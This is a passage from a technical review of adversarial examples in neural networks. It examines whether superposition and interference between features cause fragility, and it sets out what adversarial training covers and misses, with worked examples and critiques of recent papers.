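If a network represents 10,000 features as random directions in 1,000 dimensions, two directions typically overlap by about 0.03. An ordinary input with ten active features of strength 1 changes the reading of another feature, j, by about 0.1, because the ten contributions mostly cancel. An attacker who changes every feature by only 0.004, matching the sign of each change to the sign of that feature's overlap with j, raises the reading by about 1.

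The advantage is smaller if the limit is on the ℓ2 length of the change. In this example, raising a reading by 1 takes a change of length about 0.3, compared with 1 without overlap. The reduction factor grows roughly with the square root of the number of features per dimension, so even 100 features per dimension would make the required change only about ten times shorter. One layer's interference may therefore be too weak to explain why image networks are so fragile, although the effect could build up over several layers. An image attacker also controls pixels, not features, and may be unable to produce the ideal combination of features.

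Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition. Their toy model compresses a list of features x into fewer hidden units, h = Wx, and reconstructs it as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). With five features, two hidden units and no sparsity, the model represented the two most important features at right angles and did not represent the rest. When the features were sparse enough, it represented all five. The ReLU and a negative bias b remove small amounts of interference, and superposition did not occur without the ReLU. They also found preliminary evidence of a link to adversarial examples, but said it was very unclear which of their results would carry over to real networks.

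### Changing superposition and changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the link in both directions in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They used the same kind of model, with 100 features and 20 hidden units, and measured superposition as the number of features represented per hidden dimension. Their attacks changed the input by up to 10% of the average input length to try to maximise the reconstruction error.

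To vary the amount of superposition, they trained 30 models on data of different sparsity. In the densest data, every feature was present in every input, and in the sparsest, each feature was present in a tenth of inputs. Sparser data led to more superposition and greater vulnerability. Vulnerability dipped where the model had arranged its features in opposite pairs, because each feature then overlaps with only one other, leaving an attacker few overlaps to combine.

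Gorton and Lewis trained new models on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs to change robustness. At a given sparsity, these models represented fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable than standard models. In one pair they examined closely, the average overlap was about twice as large in the standard model as in the robust one.

The first intervention changes the data as well as the overlap between features. A model that represents more features also gives an attacker more features to manipulate, which could make it more vulnerable regardless of overlap. Gorton and Lewis argue that evaluating on sparser data should, if anything, make models look more robust, because fewer of their ReLUs are active. The adversarially trained models help separate these effects, since they differ from the standard models on the same data. But they were often more robust than their level of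 superposition would predict, so something besides the number of features per dimension must also affect robustness.

The true features of a real network are unknown, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that approximate a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They trained these autoencoders on ResNet18 image networks with four levels of adversarial training. With the same number of dictionary directions per image, reconstruction error was lower for the more robust networks, which they interpret as less superposition. This tests only whether robustness affects superposition, because they had no way to change superposition in a ResNet18 and measure the effect on its robustness.

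Adversarial training could plausibly lower the autoencoder's error just by making a network discard features, although Gorton and Lewis say they know of no change other than reduced superposition that would lower it. Suppose one network has 40 perpendicular features, 8 of them active in each image, and another has 400, with 80 active. Neither has any superposition, but an autoencoder that may use 8 directions per image can reconstruct the first network's activations perfectly and misses most of the second's.

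They also counted how many dictionary directions were active under attack. In the last stage of the network, the count rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under PGD, which is consistent with an attack combining many features. A one-step attack raised it only to 128. But the autoencoders had learned from ordinary activations, so they may need more directions to describe any unusual state.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, obtained a different result with another measure. They calculate the share p_i of total activation that each autoencoder feature receives, and define the effective number of features as

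$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i}.$$

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one feature has 97% of the activation and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. In toy models, this measure correlated at 0.94 with the true value.

Adversarial training sometimes increased F while improving robustness. F rose on simple tasks when the network had ample capacity, and fell on harder tasks or in smaller networks. The pattern held for several architectures, including ResNet-18, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Bereska and colleagues conclude that it contradicts the simple hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. It does contradict the prediction that adversarial training always reduces the number of features. But F does not measure the angles between features, and adding features forces their directions to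 overlap only once there are more features than dimensions.

### Predicting an attack from the geometry

If interference causes an adversarial example, the overlaps should predict which perturbation works. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on a task where the correct answer is known even after an attack. Each input lists some evidence for each class, and the true label is the class with the most evidence. The network compresses the input with a matrix W_e into fewer dimensions than there are classes, then scores each class c by its direction w_c. The best way to raise class t relative to class s, for a given ℓ2 length, is

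$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s).$$

In this task, the network learns to store evidence for a class along roughly the direction it uses to score that class. The formula therefore changes the evidence for each class in proportion to how much its direction overlaps with w_t − w_s. The three directions in the earlier example show the effect. Suppose the true class is A and the attacker wants the answer C:

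| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before the attack | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Network's scores | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best direction of change | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Evidence after the attack | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Network's scores | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The network now classifies the input as C, the class with the least evidence. Most of the change went into B, which is neither the original class nor the target. Perturbations like this could easily look arbitrary to a person.

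Stevinson and colleagues compared the perturbations given by the formula with those that PGD found. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30. Random directions scored about 0. This match is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks, because PGD would also approximately match the formula in a linear network without superposition. The network is linear, so the formula gives the gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD follows gradients.

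In the more informative control experiment, the network had as many dimensions as classes. It learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered which class had the most evidence. When the number of dimensions was fixed, adding classes steadily lowered robust accuracy.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. "Sufficient" here has to mean that superposition can create vulnerability on its own, not that it always does, because some arrangements are harmless. If the three directions in the example were 120 degrees apart, each score would be 1.5 times the evidence for that class minus half the total evidence. The scores would always rank the classes correctly, so no adversarial example would exist. Any number of classes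 can be arranged this way in a space with one fewer dimension than there are classes. Stevinson and colleagues also stress that the specific geometry matters, not only the degree of compression.

The geometry also offers an explanation of transfer. Rotating all of a network's internal directions together leaves their overlaps unchanged, so two networks that differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks. Stevinson and colleagues varied how the evidence for different classes occurred together in the training data, then trained networks from different random starts:

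| Evidence in the training data | Arrangement of directions across networks | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Independent between classes | Varied widely | 5% |
| Classes occur in pairs | Partly fixed | 33% |
| Neighbouring classes in a ring occur together | Nearly identical, apart from rotation | 98% |

Features that often occur together would interfere often, so training separates them. When correlations are strong, only one arrangement is good, and every network learns it. On this account, the data can give networks a shared weakness even when the perturbation is made mostly of features unrelated to the target class.

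Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, networks that process an image as a set of patches, to classify images. Each network had a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the perturbation pushed towards every class and compared the results with those predicted from the overlaps between class directions, leaving out the original and target classes. The correlation fell from 0.89 with 2 dimensions to 0.16 with 10 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100 on CIFAR-100. An attack that turned a truck into a car also raised the score for ship and lowered the score for horse.

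A high correlation is partly built into this comparison. Let J be the matrix that describes how small pixel changes move the narrow layer. A small gradient attack changes the score for class c by an amount proportional to

$$w_c^{\top}JJ^{\top}(w_t - w_s),$$

while the prediction is w_cᵀ(w_t − w_s). If pixel changes can move the narrow layer about equally easily in every direction, the two are proportional. The correlation therefore shows that attacks have side effects on overlapping classes. It does not show how much of the network's vulnerability the overlap causes.

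Overlap between class directions cannot be the whole explanation. A ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions in its last layer, far more than CIFAR-10's ten classes need, and PGD still fools such networks on almost every image. Stevinson and colleagues reply that a network may use far fewer dimensions than it has. In their transformers without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions holding 95% of the variance from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay might then increase interference while also shrinking leftover random weights in directions where the data do not vary. But six dimensions for ten classes is an extreme case, and at 29 dimensions the correlation was weak. If superposition makes ordinary CIFAR-10 networks fragile, it probably does so in earlier layers, where nobody knows the true features.

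### Which features adversarial training drops

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect the two accounts by proposing that adversarial training removes non-robust features, which leaves the network with fewer features to store and therefore less superposition.

Elimadi used Gorton and Lewis's toy model with 100 features, multiplying 30 by 6.0 to make them strong and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. The weak features stood for non-robust ones. At all four sparsity levels, adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 features and kept the other 30. At the two highest sparsity levels, standard training dropped none.

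The result follows almost directly from the sizes of the features and the limit on the attacker. At 90% sparsity, about three strong features are active in a typical input, each with a value near 5.7. The average input length is then about 9.4, and the attacker may change the input by a tenth of that, or 0.94. A weak feature is never larger than 0.2, so erasing all seven that are typically active takes a change of length 0.5, about half the limit. The attacker can change a strong feature by at most about 16%.

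Dropping the weak features also adds little error, since all 70 together account for about 0.3% of the variance that the model has to reconstruct. Copying one of them faithfully reduces the average squared error by about 0.003 per input, but it lets an attacker who uses the whole allowance on that feature add an error of almost 0.9. It is therefore unsurprising that adversarial training dropped the weak features. A test with feature strengths spread evenly between 0.2 and 6.0 would show where the cutoff falls and whether overlap shifts it.

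The "dropped none" result for standard training also needs some caution, because Elimadi counts a feature as represented if its direction has a length of at least 0.01. The model uses that direction once to store the feature and once to reconstruct it, so a feature at this threshold is reconstructed at only 0.01% of its original value.

Another of Elimadi's experiments fits the proposal less well. All 100 features had the same distribution, so none was more fragile than another, yet adversarial training still dropped more features than standard training. Elimadi attributes this to distinct classes of feature, but the data contained none. Interference is a better explanation, since an attacker increases the loss from every overlap and storing fewer features reduces the overlap. Elimadi also chose the four sparsity levels from the range where adversarial training consistently dropped more features,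 so finding the effect at all four adds little evidence.

The definition by Ilyas and colleagues requires a feature to predict a separate class label, and none of these toy features does. Elimadi's weak features are useful only for reconstructing themselves, and the paper calls them an approximation. The experiment shows that adversarial training discards signals smaller than the attack, but it cannot show that the signals a real image network discards are the ones that helped it classify.

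### Rival explanation or account of storage

Gorton and Lewis present superposition in their title as an alternative to bugs, and take seriously the possibility that it is the primary cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues describe it as complementing explanations based on the data. Stevinson and colleagues' view seems easier to defend, because in their experiments correlations in the data determine the geometry of the features in superposition, which in turn determines the attack.

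Superposition adds a source of fragility that the data-based account lacks. A feature can be robust in the data, such as the outline of a cat, and still become fragile because its direction overlaps with hundreds of others. The next layer receives the outline plus interference, which an attacker can manipulate. As in the earlier edge-brightness example, the interference may have no predictive value. This combination also resembles the dense mixture in Allen-Zhu and Li's proof, where a neuron learns one pattern plus a small amount of every other. Their patterns were all perpendicular, however, so a harmful mixture can arise without any shortage of dimensions.

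Training on relabelled images does not cleanly separate the accounts, because it could succeed even if perturbations consist largely of interference. In the three-class example, the best attack from A to C adds more evidence for B than for C, and the best attack from B to C mostly adds evidence for A. Averaged over both starting classes, though, the perturbations add twice as much evidence for C as for A or for B, so a new network could learn to recognise C from randomly relabelled inputs.

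The accounts differ in their predictions for larger networks. If fragility comes mainly from a shortage of dimensions, a wider network trained on the same data could keep its features further apart and become more robust without losing accuracy. If the most accurate classifier has to use fragile signals, as in the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, extra width would not help. A comparison would have to check that the wider network did not use the extra dimensions to store more features, as might well happen under standard training.

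### Single neurons and overlapping directions

Researchers first proposed superposition largely to explain why single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation was wrong for InceptionV1, the image network that supplied the best-known examples. Almost no neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable, but 99% to 100% were after changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data. When a network had less room, its neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of one kind of car, and did not combine unrelated ones.

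Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. A preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% had one main job and another 7% or so had two related jobs. Cammarata offers the figure as a rough guide, and it depends on how many weak activations are counted and what qualifies as one job.

The following month, Anthropic's alignment blog published related findings in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to a language model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds the word "John". Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once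 in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

These claims are about neurons, while the interference account is about directions, and either can be true without the other. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists several ways a neuron can respond to unrelated things without superposition. In a simple rotation, for example, two features with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) each activate both neurons, but they do not interfere because they are perpendicular.

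Even if every neuron in a transformer's MLP layers had exactly one meaning, the residual stream could still represent more features than it has dimensions. The residual stream is the shared set of numbers that passes from layer to layer. The MLP layers process each position in the text separately, and each of their neurons adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the stream. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 such neurons and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so these vectors cannot all be perpendicular. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) likewise expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much noise.

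Cammarata's observation about smaller networks bears most directly on adversarial examples. If a crowded network merges similar concepts, interference should mostly link related features, leaving fewer unrelated ones for an attacker to combine. Stevinson and colleagues' transformers partly fit this description. The directions for cat and dog lay close together, but the attack on the truck also changed the score for horse, an unrelated class.

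Other neuron studies measure how few neurons a model needs for ordinary text. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied in one language model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models, holding the rise in loss at 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token (a word or part of a word) in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest.

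Sparse activity on ordinary inputs is compatible with the interference account and even supports it, because sparsity lets features have overlapping directions with little interference. Removing weak activations tests their effect on average text. In the example with 10,000 features, the average input also produces almost no interference, yet an attacker who coordinates thousands of tiny changes can activate any feature. To test the account, researchers would have to attack these language models and measure whether the weak activations add up.

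The assumption that features are directions may be too simple. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when applied at different strengths. If a direction represented one feature, scaling up the vector should only have strengthened that feature. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered towards one task but whose sum steered towards an unrelated one. Overlap alone could explain the second result, since two features' directions can add up to a third's, but it does not explain the first.

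## What adversarial training covers in image classifiers, and what it misses

Adversarial training treats fragile signals, leftover weights and interference between features the same way, because it trains the network against any small change to the input that raises the loss, whatever the cause.

### The algorithm

Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
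2. Move each image to a random point in the perturbation set, which allows each colour value to change by up to 8 of 255 levels.
3. Take seven PGD steps of 2 levels each.
4. Calculate the gradient of the loss on the perturbed images with respect to the weights, and update the weights once.
5. Discard the perturbed images and repeat with the next batch.

Adversarial training creates a new perturbation against the current network each time an image comes up. This requires eight gradient calculations per update instead of one.

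Step 4 treats the perturbation as fixed, although changing the weights would also change the best attack. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut if the loss is smooth and the search finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly, because ReLU networks have kinks and PGD only approximates the maximum. The loss on perturbed images still fell steadily during training.

Standard training gave this architecture 95.2% accuracy on ordinary test images. Adversarial training gave it 87.3% on the same images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The adversarially trained network still scored 86.0% on images perturbed to fool a standard copy, but only 64.2% on images perturbed to fool a second adversarially trained copy. Adversarial training had thus removed most of the weaknesses the network would have shared with standard networks, but adversarially trained networks still shared some weaknesses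 with each other.

Adversarial training also needs a large network. When Mądry and colleagues trained some small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same class, even though they could learn the task by standard training.

### Every direction at once in a linear model

A linear model shows how training on one perturbation per image can protect against all the others. Let the score be w·x, with its sign as the predicted class, and let the label y be +1 or −1. The margin y(w·x) is positive when the model is right. An attacker who adds δ changes the margin by the sum of all the terms y w_i δ_i. If each δ_i can be anything from −ε to ε, each term can fall to −ε|w_i|, which happens at δ_i = −yε sign(w_i). The coordinates do not constrain one another, so every term can reach its minimum at once:

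$$\min_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\ y\,w\cdot(x+\delta) = y\,w\cdot x - \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|.$$

For an image with 3,072 values, the perturbation set is a box with 2^3,072 corners. That is too many to list, but the formula gives the worst one directly. If the margin is still positive at that corner, no perturbation in the box can change the answer. If the limit is instead on the perturbation's ℓ2 length, the worst perturbation lowers the margin by ε times the ℓ2 length of w.

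The sum includes every weight, even those that the training data leave undetermined. Consider a coordinate that is zero in every training example. Under standard training its weight never moves. Under attack the coordinate becomes −yε sign(w_i), and with a logistic loss and learning rate η each step of gradient descent moves the weight towards zero by

$$\frac{\eta\,\varepsilon}{1+e^{m}},$$

where m is the margin under attack. With η = 0.1, ε = 0.031 and m = 2, that is about 0.00037 per step, so a leftover weight of 0.03 disappears in about 80 steps. The same push shrinks the weight of a predictive coordinate if its average agreement with the label is smaller than ε. Training thus removes non-robust features and leftover weights by the same mechanism.

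The push weakens as the margin m grows, and is about 18 times weaker at m = 5 than at m = 2. Leftover weights can therefore remain for a long time if the model already withstands the attack by a large margin.

Deep networks have no formula for the worst-case perturbation, so adversarial training has to search for it and can only be as thorough as that search. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on large perturbations computed in one step learned to handle only those, and had no robustness to projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches over many steps.

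Weak searches for adversarial perturbations also make networks look safer than they are. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests published defences with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks. At the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 8/255, three of the defences on the leaderboard keep less than 0.3% accuracy. AutoAttack can miss perturbations too. One network kept 18.50% accuracy under it, but only 7.40% when the attackers restarted parts of the search more often.

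### When the attack goes stale

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that adversarial training can fail to remove non-robust features from a linear model even when the search for the worst perturbation is exact. In the procedure they analysed, the attacker finds the worst perturbation for the current weights, training fits the weights completely to the perturbed examples, and the two steps repeat.

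If a coordinate has a mean of 0.01y and a positive weight, an attack with a limit of 0.02 shifts the mean to −0.01y. The coordinate then points to the wrong class in the perturbed data, so the best-fitting weight is negative. The next attack shifts the original mean the other way, to 0.03y, and the best-fitting weight becomes positive again. Balcan and colleagues proved that with enough such coordinates and a strong enough penalty on large weights, the weights never converge.

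They ran alternating training on data with 2,000 coordinates of this kind and one robust coordinate that matched the label 70% of the time. The classifier reached 100% accuracy on ordinary inputs and 0% under attack. They then put the formula for the worst-case attack into the loss and minimised it directly, which gave 70% accuracy in both conditions. Both methods used an exact attack, but the direct method penalises each weight for the attack it would allow, while alternating training updates the weights as if the last attack would not change.

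The paper describes this as a game between an attacker and a trainer. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. Balcan and colleagues proved that every equilibrium of this game has the same classifier, which gives non-robust features no weight. In the equilibrium they construct, the attacker moves the means of these features to exactly zero instead of reversing them. The trainer could still learn from reversed features, as the experiments with fixed wrong labels also showed, but features with zero mean give it no signal to learn.

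How much this matters in practice depends on how many times training updates the weights between attacks. Mądry and colleagues' algorithm updates them only once per attack. In a linear model, that single update is the same as a step of the direct method, except where a weight is exactly zero. Balcan and colleagues' MNIST results fit this. When they separated handwritten 0s from 1s with ε = 64/255, the two methods were about equally robust with one gradient step per attack. The alternating method's robust accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower with two steps than with one, and almost 20 points lower with three. With five steps, its robust accuracy after ten rounds was about 20%, compared with 80% for the direct method.

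The theorem therefore mainly shows the danger of training for long on stored attacks. It is consistent with Li and Li's proof that adversarial training suppresses non-robust features in a two-layer network, because their algorithm keeps updating the attack as the weights change.

### How many directions matter

The search would be unnecessary if an attacker needed only a few directions and training could penalise those directly. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, tested this idea in August 2026 on a small convolutional network for MNIST.

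Johnson and Rim start from the fact that when a ReLU layer sets an input's negative values to zero, it removes the input's component along a single direction v, specific to that input. For example, if the values are (3, −4, −3), v is (0, −0.8, −0.6), and removing the component along v leaves (3, 0, 0). Each ReLU layer thus supplies one direction per image, and multiplying that direction by the transposed weights of the earlier layers turns it into a pattern of pixels. The network had seven ReLU layers after they rewrote its max-pooling operations as ReLUs, so each image had seven directions, out of 784 possible dimensions.

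AutoAttack fooled the network on 28.01% of test images with perturbations of up to a tenth of the image's ℓ2 norm. Johnson and Rim then removed the part of each perturbation that lay in that image's seven-dimensional subspace, and the success rate fell to 9.20%. When they instead removed the part in a random seven-dimensional subspace, the rate fell only to 25.42%. Removing the seven directions they had identified therefore stopped about two thirds of the successful attacks.

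The small number of directions, seven, is less surprising than it sounds, because where a network behaves linearly, the difference between two class scores depends on a single direction in the input. With ten classes, nine directions are therefore enough to describe all an attacker can achieve near one image. The seven directions also differ from image to image, so the whole data set may involve far more.

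The two-thirds figure is the share of images for which the attack was undone, not the share of each perturbation that lies in the subspace. A random seven-dimensional subspace contains on average only 0.9% of a vector's squared length, but removing the part of the perturbation in such a subspace still undid about 9% of the successful attacks. Many of those attacks had probably only just crossed the decision boundary, so removing any moderately useful part of the perturbation would have undone them.

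The reverse test gave a weaker result. Johnson and Rim moved images along each of the seven directions separately. Steps as long as the attack limit fooled the network on only 0.64% of images. Steps of up to three times the limit fooled it on 7.79%, compared with 1.88% for random directions. AutoAttack therefore relies on more than any one of these directions.

Mądry and colleagues had earlier doubted that a small subspace captures the full range of attacks. When they ran PGD from random starting points on the same image, the perturbations it found were almost perpendicular to one another. Both findings can be true, because two perturbations that each have a fifth of their length along a shared direction, and are otherwise unrelated, are about 88 degrees apart.

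Johnson and Rim also trained a network with a penalty on the output changes that correspond to these directions, and compared it with 40-step adversarial training. Both methods aimed at ℓ2 changes of 7.5% of the image's length. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Attack limit | Standard training | Penalty on listed directions | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 2% of image length | 98.63% | 98.97% | 99.02% |
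| ℓ2, 7.5% | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.64% |
| ℓ2, 15% | 17.54% | 60.33% | 76.03% |
| ℓ∞, 0.15 per pixel | 0.00% | 12.57% | 47.76% |

Each pass through the data took 12.7 seconds with the penalty, compared with 110.5 seconds with adversarial training. The penalty provided much of the protection against ℓ2 attacks, but the search found weaknesses that the list missed, especially for large perturbations.

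Johnson and Rim stress that the two methods perform equally well at small limits. MNIST is too easy for that comparison to be very informative, since even the standard network is 98.63% accurate at the 2% limit and the two defences differ by only five test images in 10,000. Johnson and Rim make no claim about higher-resolution images. MNIST digits are plain strokes on a black background, without the fine textures that supply many fragile signals in photographs. A result on MNIST can show that a few directions sometimes account for most successful attacks, but it can't be used to estimate the number of such directions for photographs.

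### Sensitivity inside the network

Adversarial training constrains the network's final answer but not its internal representation. *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (Rajput, 2026) examines what remains in that representation after standard training and after adversarial training.

The paper's theorem concerns data in which the label is a number, made up of a signal, a nuisance multiplied by a constant ρ, and noise. A nuisance is a property that predicts the label in the training data but that the user would not want the network to rely on, such as a scanner artefact in chest X-rays. The model consists of an encoder, which turns the input into a representation, and a decoder, which turns the representation into a prediction and can magnify differences by at most a factor L. Any such model that minimises the average squared error satisfies

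$$\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|J\|_F^2 \ \ge\ \frac{\sigma^2\rho^2}{L^2}\,C.$$

The matrix J describes how the representation responds to small changes in the input, and ‖J‖_F, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, measures the total sensitivity. The left side approximates the squared distance that random noise of standard deviation σ moves the representation. C is a positive constant that depends only on the data.

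The proof has three steps. A model that ignores the nuisance has an average squared error at least ρ² above the minimum, so the best model must use it. The best model's prediction changes by ρ for each unit of nuisance. The decoder can magnify a change in the representation by at most L, so each unit of nuisance must move the representation by at least ρ/L. With ρ = 0.5 and L = 2, for example, it moves by at least 0.25.

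The theorem makes precise the argument that networks learn fragile signals because those signals are useful. It does not cover directions that are absent from the data, or nuisances that add no information once the signal is known. For the network in Rajput's main experiment, the bound was also 100 to 1,000 times lower than the measured sensitivity, so the theorem accounts for very little of that sensitivity.

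That experiment trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Rajput measured total sensitivity and also devised a score for the layout of the classes. The score is the average distance between the representations of images in the same class, divided by the average distance between class centres. A lower score means tighter and better separated classes.

| Training | Total sensitivity | Layout score | Accuracy of a linear classifier on the last layer |
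|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34.58 | 1.093 | 68.2% |
| PGD, limit 4/255 | 2.99 | 1.353 | 67.3% |
| Virtual adversarial training | 5.01 | 1.276 | 78.75% |
| Matching under random noise | 8.08 | 0.904 | 79.55% |

PGD training reduced total sensitivity more than elevenfold but made the layout worse. Rajput attributes this to PGD suppressing the response along the attacked direction and letting the remaining sensitivity concentrate elsewhere. The last row of the table shows Rajput's alternative, which penalises any movement of the representation under random noise. The PGD figures for sensitivity and layout are averages over three training runs, and the other figures come from one run each.

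Total sensitivity covers every direction, so its fall suggests that PGD training reduces sensitivity in many directions, not just one. However, some of the fall could come from a change of scale. Dividing a network's internal values by ten and multiplying them by ten in the next layer would cut sensitivity tenfold without changing any prediction or the layout score. Rajput found the same L for standard training and noise matching, but that comparison does not show whether a change of scale explains part of the fall under PGD.

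The layout score is a poor guide to a network's performance. Virtual adversarial training, which uses the perturbations that most change the network's output and finds them without labels, had a worse layout than standard training but was about 10 points more accurate. The comparison between PGD and standard training also depends on the test. When random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 was added to the images, the PGD network had the better layout, scoring 1.461 against 1.584 for the standard network.

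The best layout did not bring much adversarial robustness either. Under a one-step attack with a limit of 4/255, the noise-matched network was 45.30% accurate and the standard one 44.50%. Rajput treats robustness to attacks as outside the paper's scope. The results show that adversarial training can leave the classes spread out in the representation, but they do not show that attackers can exploit this spread.

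### Other kinds of perturbation

The worst-case formula covers changes in every direction, but only up to the stated limit and only in the norm used to measure it. In the earlier example with one robust coordinate (y) and 100 fragile ones (0.1y), protecting a classifier against one kind of attack can expose it to another. As before, one attacker can move every coordinate by up to 0.2. A second attacker can change any coordinates, as long as the sizes of the changes add up to at most 1.5 (a limit on the ℓ1 norm). The second attacker does best by putting the whole change on the coordinate with the largest weight.

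| Classifier uses | Margin without attack | After the 0.2 attack on every coordinate | After the concentrated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the robust coordinate | 1 | 0.80 | −0.50 |
| Only the fragile coordinates | 1 | −1.00 | 0.85 |
| A mixture | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The mixture, which has a weight of 0.61 on the robust coordinate and 0.039 on each fragile one, narrowly withstands both attacks. If the second attacker's limit rises to 2, no linear classifier withstands both. Which features count as fragile therefore depends on the attacker, and protecting a network against one attack may require weakening its protection against another.

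Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, extended adversarial training to several kinds of attack by generating one perturbation of each kind for every image and training on the most harmful one. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) cites them among those who found that ordinary adversarial training overfits to the kind of perturbation it uses. It also proposes a method that takes less computation and does not use every kind of perturbation at each step, based on the conjecture that training only has to cover all the kinds over time.

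In practice, some protection carries over to attacks outside the training limits. In Johnson and Rim's experiment, adversarial training with ℓ2 perturbations raised accuracy from zero to 47.76% under ℓ∞ changes of 0.15 per pixel. Those changes can have an ℓ2 length of up to 4.2, about six times the training limit. But protection can end abruptly. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network with ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, and its accuracy fell sharply soon after the attack passed that limit. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from RobustBench with ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, and reports that this exposed worst-case failures that a test with one norm misses.

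Training on several norms still covers only the kinds of change that the developers included. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees, for example, can change many pixels by far more than 8 levels without changing what the photograph shows. Adversarial training can also make a network worse at handling changes that were not part of its training, as Yin and colleagues found with simulated fog.

### Beyond the training examples

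Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 protects only a small box around each training image. A photograph lies outside that box if any of its 3,072 values differs from the training image's by more than 8 levels, so practically every new photograph lies outside. Robust accuracy on test images therefore depends on how well the protection generalises. The constraint is weaker still far from any photograph, and even the most robust network in Salvatore and colleagues' comparison had class regions that varied in many more directions than real images do.

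*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that in a simple data model, robust learning can need far more examples than standard learning, whatever the algorithm or type of model. Its experiments on common image data sets show a similar gap.

A calculation for one simple classifier shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose each input has 10,000 coordinates. Each coordinate has a mean of +1 or −1, depending on the class, plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. The attacker can move each coordinate by 0.5, half the size of its mean, so every coordinate is robustly useful. The classifier's weights are the average of its training examples, each multiplied by its label.

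With a single training example, this classifier is right about 99.99% of the time on ordinary inputs. Its weights consist mostly of that example's noise, but on a new input the resulting errors largely cancel, and the average margin is 10,000. An attacker can make the errors all add up in the same direction. The absolute values of the weights sum to about 40,700, and the attack lowers the margin by half that, about 20,300, so robust accuracy is practically zero. With ten training examples, the weights contain less noise, the attack lowers the margin by only about 7,500, and robust accuracy is about 99.5%. A network can therefore be fragile without relying on any non-robust feature, because it has seen too few examples to measure the robust ones accurately.

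Some of the additional data can be unlabelled. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) divide the robust error into two parts. The first is the error on ordinary images, which requires labels to measure. The second is how often a slight change to an image can change the network's answer, which training can reduce without labels. Adding unlabelled images improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

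*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes a proof by Chen and colleagues that a larger training set can widen the gap in ordinary accuracy between robust and standard models.

### Robust accuracy and its price in 2026

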